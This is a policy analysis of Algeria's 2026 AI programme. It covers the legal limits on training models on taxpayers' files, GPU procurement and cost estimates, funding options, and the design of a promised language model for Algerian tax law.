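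Article 9 is a bigger obstacle because it requires a public body to collect data for specific purposes and bars it from later processing them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Taxpayers hand over their accounts so that the state can work out what they owe. A model that helps officers check those accounts is arguably compatible with this purpose, but a general assistant for every ministry would be much harder to justify. The article also lets the national data protection authority allow a body to keep data longer for scientific purposes, but this does not permit any new use of the data.

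Handing the files to a university could require the authority's prior authorisation, which DLA Piper says is needed for communication to a third party. However, the law doesn't count a subcontractor as a third party, so the directorate could instead hire the university team under a written contract. The team could then act only on the directorate's instructions, according to the law firm CMS's guide to Algerian law, and couldn't reuse the files for its own research.

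Linking files can take the longest. Under Article 19, public bodies that serve different public interests need authorisation before they connect their files, for example to match tax records with health insurance records. The authority has two months to decide and can extend this by another two. If it doesn't answer in time, the application fails. If the tax directorate had applied on 20 October, when the ministry promised the tax-law model within four months, the authority could have extended its review to 20 February, the model's deadline, and then let the application fail by not answering.

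The same timetable is hard to reconcile with a presidential order. On 12 July Tebboune gave the government at most one month to link data across sectors through the National Data Centre, according to APS's *President Tebboune sets one-month deadline for cross-sectoral data linkage* (2026). Perhaps the ministries already had their authorisations, or the first links involved no personal data. Reports on whether the government met the deadline are hard to find.

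Some records should not be used for training at all. The law bans the processing of data on health, religion, political opinions or union membership, with limited exceptions, and a claim for a disability allowance could reveal a taxpayer's health. CMS explains that under the 2025 amendment, only courts, authorised investigators and a few other bodies may process personal data to investigate or prosecute offences, so files on suspected tax fraud should not go to a university laboratory.

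The amendment also requires a register of processing activities and an automated log of operations. Foughali (2026), in *Recent Developments in the Protection of Personal Data under Law 25/11*, explains that the log must record each operation, the reason for it, the date and, as far as possible, who carried it out. The authority can ask to see the log.

Lawyers disagree about whether a high-risk project also needs an impact assessment, a study of the risks to people written before processing starts. CMS and DLA Piper present this as a general duty, while Foughali links it to criminal justice. Foughali's reading better fits the duty's position in Article 45 bis 6, just after articles on suspects, victims and criminal investigations. The tax directorate should write an assessment anyway, because it would struggle to defend a project that uses taxpayers' files without one.

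Once a system is built, Article 11 bars officials from basing a decision with legal effects solely on automated processing that profiles a person or evaluates aspects of their personality. The ban would probably cover a score that predicts who will cheat on their taxes. It might not cover a program that only applies the correct rate to a declared income, so Article 11 may not guarantee that a human reviews every tax assessment.

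The data protection authority has little public record on questions like these. Gide's *Personal Data Protection* lists four decisions from December 2025 to May 2026, which concern data protection officers, drug tests in recruitment, workplace cameras and biometric attendance checks. The first public body to ask about training a model on its files would set a precedent. It should also send a complete application, since 174 of the 228 files that the authority received in its first three months were still waiting for further information at the end of October 2023, according to DLA Piper. The authority may have become faster since then.

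### Tax secrecy, classification and hosting

Article 40 of Law 18-07 imposes professional secrecy on anyone who learns of personal data through their work, even after they leave the job. Tax law also requires tax officials to keep the affairs of both individuals and companies secret. A permit from the data protection authority wouldn't necessarily lift that duty. Before any outside engineer opens a real file, the tax directorate's lawyers need to confirm in writing that tax law allows it.

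Before decree 25-320, each ministry classified its data in its own way, according to AlgeriaTech's *From Fragmented Data to Sovereign Architecture*. The decree sets common levels, and AlgeriaTech's *What Decree 25-320 Establishes* lists them as public, internal, restricted and confidential. On this scale, statutes would be public and taxpayers' files presumably confidential, but an official has to classify those files from the decree itself, not from a trade site's summary. Permission to train AI on the data is a separate decision.

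A 2017 hosting rule requires companies that sell cloud services to put their infrastructure in Algeria, store customers' data there, keep a backup and refrain from using or disclosing the data, according to CMS. The rule may not apply to a ministry that runs its own servers, because the ministry isn't selling a cloud service. The August roadmap, which isn't legally binding, would put administrative data in national data centres.

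The rules for personal data are stricter. Sending them abroad generally requires the data protection authority's permission, and the law forbids it outright if the transfer is likely to endanger public security or the state's vital interests. An officer who pastes a taxpayer's file into a chatbot on foreign servers is probably sending personal data abroad. These rules do not prevent a university from downloading a foreign open-weight model and training it further in Algeria.

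### Tax statutes and taxpayers' files

The table shows how the eight steps apply to two kinds of tax document. Most of the work on published statutes is editorial because they contain no personal data, while taxpayers' files need a legal decision at almost every step.

| Step | Tax statutes | Taxpayers' files |
|---|---|---|
| List | Tax codes, finance acts and decrees, with their dates | Returns, assessments and letters, with the office that holds them |
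| Owner | An office that follows changes in the law | The office that manages the files |
| Classification | Public | Probably confidential |
| Legal basis | Personal data law and tax secrecy don't apply | Public task, compatible purpose and an exception to tax secrecy |
| Cleaning and linking | Connect each article to its amendments | Remove duplicates; get authorisation before linking to other bodies' files |
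| Access | Anyone may read; a few editors may change the reference copy | Officers on the case; builders get invented files |
| Log | Which version went into the model | Who opened which file, when and why |
| Correction | Replace the text when the law changes | Correct the file within ten days and tell recipients |

If a trader's file shows a debt she has already paid, she can demand a free correction. The directorate has to make it within ten days, and she can go to the data protection authority if it doesn't, according to CMS.

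If a model has already trained on the file, engineers have no reliable way to find the trader's debt in its weights and change it. The model may also have memorised parts of the file, which it could then repeat to an officer with no right to see them. Retraining the model without the file would solve both problems but is too expensive to do for every complaint.

The directorate can avoid this by keeping files out of training and using retrieval, in which a program looks up the relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The files stay in the database, so a correction takes effect the next time someone asks. The program can also check whether the officer may open the file.

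Replacing names with codes is a weaker protection. Under the law, personal data includes information that identifies someone indirectly, such as an identification number, and a file on the only cement works in a district identifies its owner even without a name. Tax specialists could instead invent a few hundred files with realistic mistakes. These would miss some oddities of real cases, but builders could share them freely.

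Court judgments and the directorate's replies to individual taxpayers don't fit either column. They show how officials apply the law in practice, but they often name people, so someone has to remove the identifying details before builders can use them as freely as statutes. Work on the tax-law model can begin in the meantime with the published texts (a later section covers how to prepare them).

### What a national data centre protects against

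Storing data in Algeria gives the state more control over who can demand or withhold them. A foreign court can't simply order a foreign cloud company to hand over files the company doesn't hold, and a foreign supplier can't lock a ministry out of its data by closing its account. A professional data centre is also safer than a server in a ministry basement because it has backup power, fire protection and guards. Njoya mentions recent investment in five regional centres, which could keep copies of each other's data in case of a fire or flood.

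Storing public data in Algeria does not stop an officer with a valid password from looking up a neighbour's income. Preventing that requires narrow access rules and a log that somebody reads. Local storage doesn't fix weak passwords or out-of-date software either, and attackers can reach a server in Algiers over the internet as easily as one in Paris. Bringing many ministries' data together may make matters worse, because a single break-in then exposes more. The new data-centre agency has to keep its sites secure, but each ministry still decides which of its own staff get an account.

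An Algerian data centre will almost certainly run on imported processors, network equipment and GPUs. Their built-in software may have flaws that Algerian engineers can't inspect, and the manufacturer may stop providing updates. The 2017 hosting rule, as CMS summarises it, requires recent and proven equipment but doesn't require it to be Algerian, which would be unrealistic. Engineers can reduce the risk by encrypting stored data, keeping the most sensitive machines off the internet and buying from more than one supplier. Encryption helps less while a model is running, because the machine normally has to decrypt a file to process it.

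### Signs that governance is failing

Datasets without owners are the easiest failure to spot. A catalogue that lists only "Ministry of Finance" as the owner has the same problem, because no specific person is responsible for answering requests. If officials mark nearly everything confidential, they are probably classifying data out of habit, and researchers will look for ways around the rules.

A missing access log is more serious, because without one the directorate can't find out who has read a file. An auditor can test the log in an afternoon by picking ten files and asking who opened each one last month, and why. If the answer takes weeks, or every entry comes from one shared account, the log is useless.

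People who copy data outside the approved system usually mean well. A developer takes real files home on a laptop to fix a bug, or an office emails a spreadsheet because the official channel is slow. Corrections and deletions don't reach these copies. A model trained on personal files should count as a copy too, so its weights need an owner, a classification and an entry in the catalogue.

Most of these signs are visible only from inside the administration, but outsiders can check the national register, where the data protection authority publishes the authorisations it grants. If a ministry announces a system that combines several bodies' files on individuals and the register has no matching entry, journalists and members of parliament have good reason to ask why.

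## Buying computing power and paying for it

On 19 October 2026 Baddari met representatives of public and private companies to discuss how to pay for AI up to 2030. Under the plan they discussed, companies would help the state buy GPUs, according to the ministry's statement in Echorouk's *بداري يلتقي ممثلي مؤسسات اقتصادية لوضع خارطة طريق للذكاء الاصطناعي في أفق 2030* (2026). The money would also pay for research on national priorities, support the new research centre for AI and data, and help recruit specialists on special terms.

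The companies agreed to join a working group with public bodies and the "national committee" for the strategy. The group is to write a roadmap that lists needs, ways to fund them, each partner's contribution, a timetable and indicators of progress. Agreeing to help write the roadmap does not commit the companies to paying for it. El Khabar's *الجزائر تسطر برنامجا للذكاء الاصطناعي يمتد إلى غاية 2030* relied on the same statement, and neither newspaper gave an amount or named a company.

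The next day, the funding committee told the multisectoral meeting that it had made first estimates of the public money needed for infrastructure. It was also working with companies on a proposal for a joint fund, according to the communiqué in L'Expression. The ministry didn't publish the estimates, which are probably provisional because the working group had only just been asked to list what Algeria needs. By early December, no report had given the fund's size, contributors or legal form.

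One possible legal form is the FCPR, a type of venture capital fund. *برأسمال يفوق 280 مليون دينار.. اعتماد صندوق جامعي للابتكار والمؤسسات الناشئة* (فاسي, 2026) reports that COSOB, Algeria's stock market regulator, approved one in early October, a university fund for innovation and start-ups with more than 280 million dinars. Such funds buy shares in young companies to sell them at a profit, which doesn't suit a cluster that researchers use for free. An FCPR could work if a separate company owned the machines and sold time on them, but the investors would then want a high price for that time.

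The university fund is also small, with some $2 million at about 136 dinars to the dollar. It could grow to 1.2 billion dinars, or nearly $9 million, by the end of 2027, according to El Khabar's *طموحات صندوق رأس المال المخاطر الجامعي*.

### The machines Algeria already has

The best-documented AI computing centre is at the National Higher School of Artificial Intelligence (ENSIA) in Sidi Abdellah, on the outskirts of Algiers. Baddari opened it on 29 July 2025, according to Saada (2025), in *Higher Education and Scientific Research*. It has three types of Nvidia GPU, the H100, L40S and A40, according to Middle East AI News' *Algeria inaugurates national AI school data centre*. The number of GPUs is unknown, so it is unclear how much research the centre can support.

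The H100 is the most useful of the three for training large models, because it has fast memory and can exchange data quickly with other H100s. The L40S and A40 are better suited to smaller experiments, graphics and running finished models. A mixed collection is good for teaching but awkward for one large training run, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Even after the centre opened, Middle East AI News described Algeria's shortage of AI computing as acute.

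The same site may get a much larger facility. On 9 November 2026 Baddari and a Chinese delegation discussed an AI data centre at ENSIA, including its equipment, timetable and environmental requirements. The ministry's statement, as Mansheet's *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مشروع واعد بشراكة صينية* (2026) relayed it, named no Chinese company, chip or price. Telecompaper's *Algeria explores AI data centre project in partnership with China* reported that Algeria was still evaluating the project.

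Another AI centre is under construction in Oran, in western Algeria. DatacenterDynamics' *Algerian govt breaks ground on AI data center in Oran* reported the start of work without giving specifications. AlgeriaTech expected the centre to have the latest GPUs and to be open to researchers, start-ups and companies, but the opening date and terms of access were still pending. AlgeriaTech also called it the country's first AI supercomputing centre, which is hard to reconcile with the one that had already opened at ENSIA unless "supercomputing" refers to size.

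The table also includes the general-purpose data centres, but only confirmed GPUs count as AI capacity, because a data centre can hold thousands of ordinary servers and still be nearly useless for training a language model.

| Site | Latest reported stage | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| ENSIA computing centre | Open since July 2025 | Confirmed, number unknown |
| ENSIA data centre with China | Under discussion, November 2026 | None yet |
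| Oran AI centre | Under construction | Promised, specifications unpublished |
| National digital services centre, Mohammadia (Algiers) | Open since July 2026 | None confirmed |
| National data centre, Blida | Design certified, September 2026 | None confirmed |
| National disaster recovery centre | Contract awarded, November 2026 | None confirmed |

President Tebboune opened the Mohammadia centre on 5 July, according to allAfrica's *Le président de la République inaugure le Centre national...* (2026). The disaster recovery centre, which would keep state services running if a main site failed, is the only project in the table with a published price. Chinese firms won the $290 million contract, which covers construction, infrastructure, equipment and commissioning, according to MEED's *Chinese firms win $290m Algeria data centre deal* (2026). Algeria can evidently finance large digital projects,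 but there is no sign that this money will buy GPUs.

Algeria also told the UN in 2025 that it was investing in scientific computing hubs, but did not say where they were or what they contained. Some universities probably have clusters for physics or engineering that AI researchers could use. The data and infrastructure committee should make an inventory of existing machines before it orders anything, since an inventory would be cheap.

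None of this should delay the tax-law model if the equipment for it is as ready as the ministry says. ENSIA's existing centre is the obvious place to do the work.

### What the machines are for

Training a large model and answering users' questions need different computing arrangements. To train a model, hundreds of GPUs work on the same calculation and exchange results many times a minute, so they have to be close together on a very fast network. The job may last for weeks and then end. Answering questions takes far fewer GPUs per request, but they have to be available whenever an officer opens the program, including when many people file tax returns at once.

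The committee therefore needs to decide what the computers will be used for before choosing which ones to buy. Training an existing model further for one field, such as tax law, takes far less computing power than building a general model from scratch. If most users want to adapt and run existing models, Algeria can start with a few dozen GPUs in groups of eight. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs makes sense only if research teams have large projects ready or many smaller users can share it.

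Algeria could buy one national cluster or several smaller ones. Ten universities with 100 GPUs each can't easily combine them for a large training run, because connections between cities are much slower than cables inside a room. Each site also needs engineers who can keep a GPU cluster running, and they are scarce everywhere. Researchers in Constantine or Ouargla can use a cluster in Algiers over the internet.

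The main reasons to use several sites are resilience and local control. With a single site, a fire or power failure would stop all the work, and the host university might serve its own researchers first. Tunisia has a shared computing centre on the Manouba university campus, where the higher education minister inaugurated a Chinese-made supercomputer in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Un cerveau numérique géant made in Chine au service de la recherche tunisienne* (2026). The supercomputer is too new to show whether researchers elsewhere in Tunisia get a fair share.

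The best arrangement for Algeria seems to be one main cluster for training and a small separate group of GPUs for public services, so that the tax office's assistant, for example, doesn't have to wait for research jobs to finish. At present Algeria could end up with main clusters at both ENSIA and Oran. The High Commission's new data-centre agency could become a third operator before the country has a full cluster.

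### Which chips Algeria can obtain

Nvidia is the safest choice technically. ENSIA's engineers already use its GPUs, and most AI software works on them without changes. AMD, another American company, sells chips that run many of the same programs, sometimes after extra work. Huawei, a Chinese company, makes AI chips called Ascend that use their own software, so engineers have to adapt existing programs to it.

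US export rules apply to American chips even when a foreign company sells them. Rules from October 2023 required a licence to export the most powerful chips to China and several dozen other countries. Algeria doesn't appear to have been among them, which is consistent with ENSIA's purchase of H100s. But the licence requirement also covered firms with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. If a Chinese partner imported and owned the Nvidia chips at Sidi Abdellah, it might need a licence that ENSIA would not need as the direct buyer.

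A stricter US rule from January 2025 would have capped most countries' purchases of advanced GPUs, but exempted orders of up to about 1,700 a year. The US government dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. That month, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls. This is a risk for an Algerian university that also wants American chips, software or research partners.

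US export rules had changed repeatedly by 2025 and may have changed again since. Before Algeria pays a deposit, the supplier should confirm in writing which licence the order needs, who will apply for it, and who loses the money if the US government refuses. The contract should also cover spare parts and software updates, because a new rule could cut off support for machines that have already arrived.

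A Chinese partner could provide the building, power supply and cooling while Algeria bought the GPUs separately, so choosing the partner doesn't decide which chips are used. Huawei has previously announced a data centre partnership with the Algerian government, according to DatacenterDynamics, but no details followed. If the ENSIA project comes as a complete package, the committee should ask for the price of each part. Otherwise it can't tell whether a low construction price is offset by a high chip price, or whether Algerian engineers could later replace the chips with another company's.

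### What a cluster of 1,000 GPUs might cost

The following example is an illustration, not Algeria's plan. Its prices are rounded planning assumptions, not figures from current supplier offers or Algerian tenders, and the newest chips could cost considerably more. The method is more reliable than the total, and readers with a real quotation can substitute its prices.

The example uses chips that draw roughly as much power as the H100, with eight in each server. The computing equipment lasts five years and the building fifteen. The servers, network and storage draw 1.4 megawatts at full load, and cooling adds another 40%.

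| Item | Assumption | Initial cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,000 at $30,000 | $30m | $6.00m |
| Servers | 125 at $80,000, without GPUs | $10m | $2.00m |
| Network and storage | One shared system | $6m | $1.20m |
| Building, power and cooling systems | $10m per megawatt | $14m | $0.93m |
| Repairs and support | 5% of the computing equipment's price | – | $2.30m |
| Staff | 20 people at $40,000 | – | $0.80m |
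| Electricity, at 80% use | 14.8 million kWh at 5 cents | – | $0.74m |
| **Total** | | **$60m** | **$13.97m** |

A GPU-hour is one GPU available to a user for one hour. A thousand GPUs provide 8.76 million GPU-hours a year. At 80% use, researchers get about 7 million, at a cost of $1.99 each.

At 20% use, they get only 1.75 million GPU-hours. The electricity bill falls to $0.38 million, assuming idle machines draw 30% of full power, but everything else costs the same. The total is still $13.61 million a year, so each GPU-hour costs $7.77, almost four times as much.

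A start-up that needs 16 GPUs for a month would pay about $23,000 at the lower price and about $91,000 at the higher one. The state could hide this difference by giving the computing time away, but it would still have to pay for it.

Doubling the price of electricity would add only 11 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour at 80% use. An extra $10,000 on the price of each GPU would add about 36 cents, including repairs. The largest risk in the example is that the equipment becomes obsolete sooner than planned. If Algeria had to replace it after three years instead of five, the cost of a GPU-hour at 80% use would rise to $2.87.

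The example leaves out interest, import duties, taxes and the cost of land. It also assumes that the cluster opens on time. If the GPUs and other computing equipment arrived six months before the building had power, they would depreciate by $4.6 million before they could be used.

At the same exchange rate, the initial cost is about 8.2 billion dinars, nearly thirty times the capital of the university venture fund. That fund could pay for about 45 GPUs with their servers and network, if someone else provided the room. The cluster would cost about a fifth as much as the disaster recovery centre.

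### When renting is cheaper

A renter pays only for the hours used, so the choice between buying and renting depends mostly on how busy the machines would be. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the example cluster would be cheaper than renting once Algeria used more than about 53% of its capacity. At $2.50 the threshold would be 63%, and at $4 it would be 39%. These rental prices are assumptions too, and a long contract usually costs less per hour than a short one.

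Few new research clusters are used that heavily in their first year, because researchers have to learn to use them and prepare their data. Renting would let the ministry measure demand and try several kinds of chip before it spends $60 million.

Algeria's UN paper covered machines on the user's own site, public cloud services and a mixture of the two. It also mentioned spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that a provider rents out cheaply but can take back at short notice. These suit experiments that save their progress often but would be a poor choice for running a tax office's assistant.

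Limits on sending taxpayers' files out of the country would restrict how a team could use computing power rented abroad. The team could lawfully use published tax law on a foreign machine, but this would go against the August roadmap's aim of training models in Algeria. Algeria would also have to pay for the rental in foreign currency.

Renting inside Algeria would avoid most of this. Ooredoo, a Qatari telecoms group with an Algerian subsidiary, signed a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia in June 2024 to deploy its chips, according to AlgeriaTech's *Algeria breaks ground on its first AI data center in Oran*. If some of those chips are in Algeria, the state could rent from Ooredoo in the meantime. The new data-centre agency might eventually offer a similar service, since the High Commission wants its new bodies to develop cloud computing, among other capabilities, according to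 allAfrica.

The best approach is probably to rent and buy in stages. ENSIA could publish how busy its existing GPUs are, the ministry could rent more for teams that are already waiting, and Algeria could then buy a first group of perhaps 200. It would design the building's power supply for 1,000 GPUs but install the rest only when people were using the first ones. Algeria may lose a bulk discount by buying in stages, but the later GPUs would be newer models, and a mistake in the first order would cost much less.

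### State money, company money or a joint fund

The funding committee seems to be considering using both public money and company contributions. These sources differ most in what happens after the computing power is bought.

| Source | Speed | Reliability | Control over access |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | Slow if the 2027 budget has no money for it | Can cover running costs, but needs approval each year | The ministry or agency in charge |
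| Company contributions | Possibly fastest | Weak without a contract for several years | Companies may ask for reserved time |
| Joint fund | Slowest to set up | Good if contributors commit in advance | The fund's board, under its own rules |

The state budget is the natural source of money for machines that serve public research. If the 2027 budget doesn't include them, the committee may have to wait for a supplementary budget or for 2028, and a public tender would add months. A ministry may also find it easier to get money for a new building, which a minister can inaugurate, than for the fourth year of repairs.

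One large company could pay much faster. Algérie Télécom, the state-owned telecoms operator, has put 1.5 billion dinars (about $11 million) into a fund for start-ups in AI, cybersecurity and robotics, according to AlgeriaTech. The same sum would have paid for about 240 GPUs with their servers and network. It isn't known whether Algérie Télécom was among the companies at the October meeting.

Companies that contribute to the cluster will reasonably want something in return. If they paid a quarter of the example's initial cost, or $15 million, for a quarter of the computing time, they would also need to pay about $1 million a year towards repairs, staff and electricity. Otherwise, the taxpayer would subsidise their share. Algeria told the UN that it offers tax exemptions for companies' open-innovation work with start-ups and laboratories. If contributions to the cluster qualified, the state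 would pay for part of them through lost tax.

With a joint fund, one contract can settle all of this before anyone orders equipment. The fund can also hold a reserve, so that the cluster can keep running through a bad budget year or after a contributor withdraws. However, choosing a legal form, agreeing on a board and collecting the money all take time. A fund whose board consists mainly of its largest contributors could also leave universities with only the computing time the companies don't want.

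The state should pay for the first small group of GPUs, because waiting for the joint fund would delay research that needs only a modest sum. The fund could then finance the expansion. By that time, companies would know what the machines can do for them and would have an actual hourly price to negotiate.

### How failure would show

Idle machines would be the clearest sign of failure, but figures for reserved time can count them as busy. For example, a researcher may reserve 64 GPUs on Thursday, find an error in the program and go home for the weekend, leaving the GPUs unused. The operator should therefore publish the share of hours that users reserve, the share in which the chips actually do calculations, and the usual waiting time. Low use combined with long waits would suggest that the problem is the booking system rather than a lack of demand.

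A missing operating budget is visible earlier. In October the ministry spoke of money to acquire GPUs and infrastructure but didn't mention electricity, repairs or replacement. Its planned support for the research centre may cover some of these costs. In the example they come to $3.84 million a year, or more than $19 million over five years. A purchase announcement without a figure for them would be a warning. Later signs include broken servers that nobody replaces and engineers who leave because their contracts depended on the construction project.

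The last thing to look for is a published rule for allocating computing time. Without one, the people who know the director will probably get most of it. Start-ups are at particular risk because they can't plan a product around access granted as a favour. According to ITWeb, Algeria opened a cluster of AI and cybersecurity start-ups at Sidi Abdellah in April 2026, so there should be plenty of applicants near ENSIA.

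A useful rule could fit on two pages. It would set out who can apply, what start-ups pay, how much computing time the contributing companies receive and how soon applicants get an answer. It would also reserve some hours for newcomers and let the operator take back time that users have booked but don't need. Each year, the operator would publish a list of projects and the hours each one received, so that rejected applicants could check whether projects were chosen on merit or through connections.

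## Building a language model for Algerian tax law

The thematic committees have promised one AI product with a delivery date, a language model for Algerian tax law. According to the ministry's communiqué on the 20 October 2026 meeting, published in L'Expression, the language-model committee has divided up the work with the tax directorate, has its equipment and is to deliver the model within four months. That would be by 20 February 2027, counting from the meeting.

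The ministry didn't disclose the model's developers, method or budget, or name any existing model they might start from. Musa (2026) noted in *Algérie : une IA dédiée à la législation fiscale d'ici février 2027*, the most detailed account since then, that officials hadn't said whether the public could use the model or only tax officers. Later news of the project is hard to find in French or Arabic, so at the start of December almost everything known about it still came from a few lines of one communiqué.

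The design depends on who will use the model. A tax officer wants the exact article and the date it took effect, while a shopkeeper wants to know how much to pay and may ask in dialect. A service open to the public would also need more GPUs at filing time.

### One tax project or two?

In September, Baddari announced a tax management system that uses AI. بن طاهر listed it separately from the language-model committee. Musa described the October model as "programmé à court terme" (scheduled for the short term), almost exactly as Baddari had described the September system. She may have known that the two were the same project, or she may have merged them by accident. The ministry didn't link them in its October communiqué.

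Building a language model of tax legislation would be quite different from building a tax management system, because the model can work from published texts, while the system needs taxpayers' files. No source reports a plan to make the model part of the system.

The tax directorate also has digital services that people could confuse with either project. Since January 2026, businesses taxed on their actual profits have had to file online wherever the local tax office uses the Jibayatic system, according to Musa. Online payment opened to all taxpayers on 25 July. In September, the directorate and the High Commission for Digitalisation added five tax services to the state's portal, as Elbilad's *خمس خدمات جبائية رقمية جديدة تنضم إلى بوابة "Dzair Digital Services"* reported. None of these services appears to use a language model.

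### Four ways to build it

The committee could train a model from scratch, continue the training of an open-weight model, fine-tune one, or connect one to a searchable collection of tax texts. It could also combine these methods. No source reports which it chose.

To train a language model from scratch, engineers start with random weights. They collect enormous amounts of text, remove duplicates and rubbish, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then learns by predicting the next token, trillions of times. After this training, it can continue a text but isn't yet good at answering questions, so the engineers fine-tune it on example questions and answers.

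Nearly all of that text is there to teach the model Arabic, French and general knowledge. Suppose Algeria's tax codes, finance laws and circulars fill 20,000 pages in both languages, at 1,000 tokens a page. That would be 20 million tokens, or one in every 100,000 in a training set of 2 trillion.

Continued training avoids the expense of training a model from scratch. Engineers download an open-weight model and train it to predict the next token in tax texts and other Algerian legal and administrative documents. They also mix in some general text, because a model trained only on statutes tends to get worse at everything else. Afterwards, the model usually needs fine-tuning again to follow instructions well.

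This method makes a model more familiar with Algerian legal vocabulary, but it doesn't reliably keep different versions of the law separate in the model's weights. Twenty finance laws contain several rates for the same tax, and a model trained on them may produce any of those rates.

For fine-tuning, tax specialists write a few thousand questions with good answers, and engineers train the model to answer in the same way. A common shortcut, called LoRA, saves memory by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Most of the cost is human labour. Writing 5,000 examples at 15 minutes each would take 1,250 hours, or about nine weeks for four specialists.

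Fine-tuning is good for teaching a model habits, such as citing an article, asking which tax year the user means, or declining questions unrelated to tax. It is a poor way to teach facts that change every year, and a model trained on 5,000 confident answers may answer confidently when it shouldn't.

Retrieval leaves the weights as they are. It works like this:

1. Engineers split the texts into articles and record the dates between which each applied.
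2. A search program builds an index of the articles, by words and by meaning.
3. When a user asks a question, the program passes the model the articles that seem relevant for the right date.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the articles it used.

Retrieval fails when the search misses a relevant provision, for example if it finds the article that sets a tax rate but not an exemption in another law. The model might then write a wrong answer with sound citations. It can also misread an article even when the search finds the right one.

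A proposed change to the wealth tax shows how these methods differ. The government's draft finance law for 2027 would lower the tax's threshold from 100 million dinars to 80 million, according to Ennahar's *ضريبة على كل ثروة تقدر بـ8 ملايير فأكثر* (2026), so someone with 90 million dinars would start to owe it. If parliament passes the change, an editor can add the new article to a retrieval system in a few minutes. With continued training, engineers have to run the training again, and the model may still produce the old figure. With fine-tuning, somebody has to find and rewrite every example that mentions the threshold. A model trained from scratch in November would be out of date from the start.

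The table gives rough planning estimates. It uses the previous section's assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour and leaves out salaries, which would be the largest cost of every method except perhaps training from scratch.

| Method | Data needed | Final training run | Whole project | Updating | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2 trillion tokens or more | 67,000 GPU-hours, $200,000 | Over a year | Very hard | Weak reasoning; invented articles |
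| Continued training | About 1 billion tokens | 33 GPU-hours, $100 | 3 to 6 months | New run and new tests | Mixes old and new law |
| Fine-tuning | A few thousand checked answers | About half a GPU-hour, under $2 | 2 to 4 months | Rewrite examples, train again | Confident answers outside the examples |
| Retrieval | The texts, with dates | None | 2 to 4 months | Replace the text | Wrong version; missed exception |

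### The computation

Engineers estimate the work of training with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and 2 trillion tokens of text:

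6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² operations

One of ENSIA's H100s can in theory do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that most training uses. In practice, it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable speed to plan with. At that speed, the run takes about 67,000 GPU-hours, or 43 days on 64 GPUs.

So 64 H100s could finish the training run well within four months. Twenty-three could barely finish in that time if they started on the day of the October meeting and ran without stopping. A single server of eight would take 347 days. ENSIA hasn't published how many H100s it has, so this arithmetic alone can't rule out training from scratch.

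The rest of the work makes it a bad idea. Collecting and cleaning 2 trillion tokens would take a new team many months, and most teams do several trial runs before the real one. The model would also be trained on far less text than the Qwen3 models, for which Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on that much text would take 1.2 million GPU-hours, or more than two years on 64 GPUs, to match a model that anyone can already download.

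Continued training on 1 billion tokens is tiny by comparison:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

This comes to about 33 GPU-hours, or an afternoon on eight H100s. One pass through the imagined 20,000 pages of tax texts needs only 40 minutes of computation on one GPU. But training every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model in the usual way takes about 128 gigabytes of memory, before counting the text, and an H100 typically has 80, so the team would spread the job over several GPUs.

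The finished model is easier to run. Its weights take up about 16 gigabytes, well within the memory of one of ENSIA's less powerful L40S or A40 GPUs.

### What this means for the four-month deadline

Four months is enough time to do the computing for any method that starts from an existing model. The scarce resource is the time of people who know Algerian tax law. They have to find the right versions of the texts, write examples and correct the model's answers, and most of them have other jobs at the tax directorate.

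The ministry's remarks about equipment also suggest that the committee will adapt an existing model. The day before the ministry said the project's equipment was available, Baddari was still asking companies to help pay for high-performance computing, Echorouk reported. The two statements are consistent if the project needs one or two servers that already exist, but harder to reconcile if the committee intends to train a large model from scratch.

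I would use retrieval with an open-weight model, then fine-tune it lightly if it doesn't cite its sources properly. I would try continued training only if the model struggled with Algerian legal language. Some may object that this system is mostly a good search engine with someone else's model attached, when the ministry promised a "modèle linguistique". A user with a tax question is unlikely to care, but the committee might if the project's unstated purpose is to teach Algerian engineers how to train models. In that case, a small continued-training run alongside the main work would cost very little and wouldn't delay it.

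By 5 December, 46 of the 123 days had passed. A team on schedule would by then have most of the tax texts in order and a rough version of the model that could answer questions. January is likely to be difficult, because a new finance law normally takes effect on the first and the team has to add all of it before the final tests. If the team stops adding texts in December to save time, the finished model will be based on the previous year's law.

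### Preparing the texts

Algeria's tax rules are spread over several codes, including those on direct taxes, turnover taxes and tax procedures. Each year's finance law amends them. Some tax rules have never been in a tax code, such as those on customs duties and environmental taxes and the special rules for oil and gas. Decrees and ministerial orders rank below the laws, as do the circulars in which the tax directorate explains to its officers how to apply a rule.

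Finance laws often change small details that are easy to miss. The 2024 law adjusted article 282 nonies of the direct tax code, on penalties for small businesses that file their flat-tax declaration late, according to LPA Law's *Smart News loi de finances pour 2024* (2024). A year later, parliament amended article 104. A seller of shares who wants a reduced tax rate of 5% on the gain has to reinvest it by 31 December of the year after the sale, according to KPMG's *Loi de finances 2025*. The model therefore needs the date of the sale to give the right deadline, which is the end of 2026 for a sale in 2025.

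Not every rule is in a code. Companies in parts of the far south pay half the normal tax on profits from their activities there. PwC traces this to article 6 of the finance law for 2000, which article 124 of the 2025 law amended to renew the reduction for five years. A useful record of the rule would look something like this:

- Rule: 50% reduction in company tax or personal income tax
- Place: certain wilayas (provinces) of the Great South
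- Source: finance law for 2000, article 6
- Latest amendment: finance law for 2025, article 124
- Applies from: 1 January 2025
- Applies until: 31 December 2029

A team that loaded only the codes would miss this rule. If a team loaded the 2000 law without its amendments, it would probably conclude that the reduction had expired long ago.

Tax rules can also be repealed. The 2026 finance law abolished the wilaya conciliation commission, according to a document from BRITACOM, a network of tax administrations in countries along China's Belt and Road. Disputes over registration duties now follow the same procedure as disputes over other taxes. A taxpayer who relies on an old circular could still try to go to the commission, and might lose the right to appeal in the meantime.

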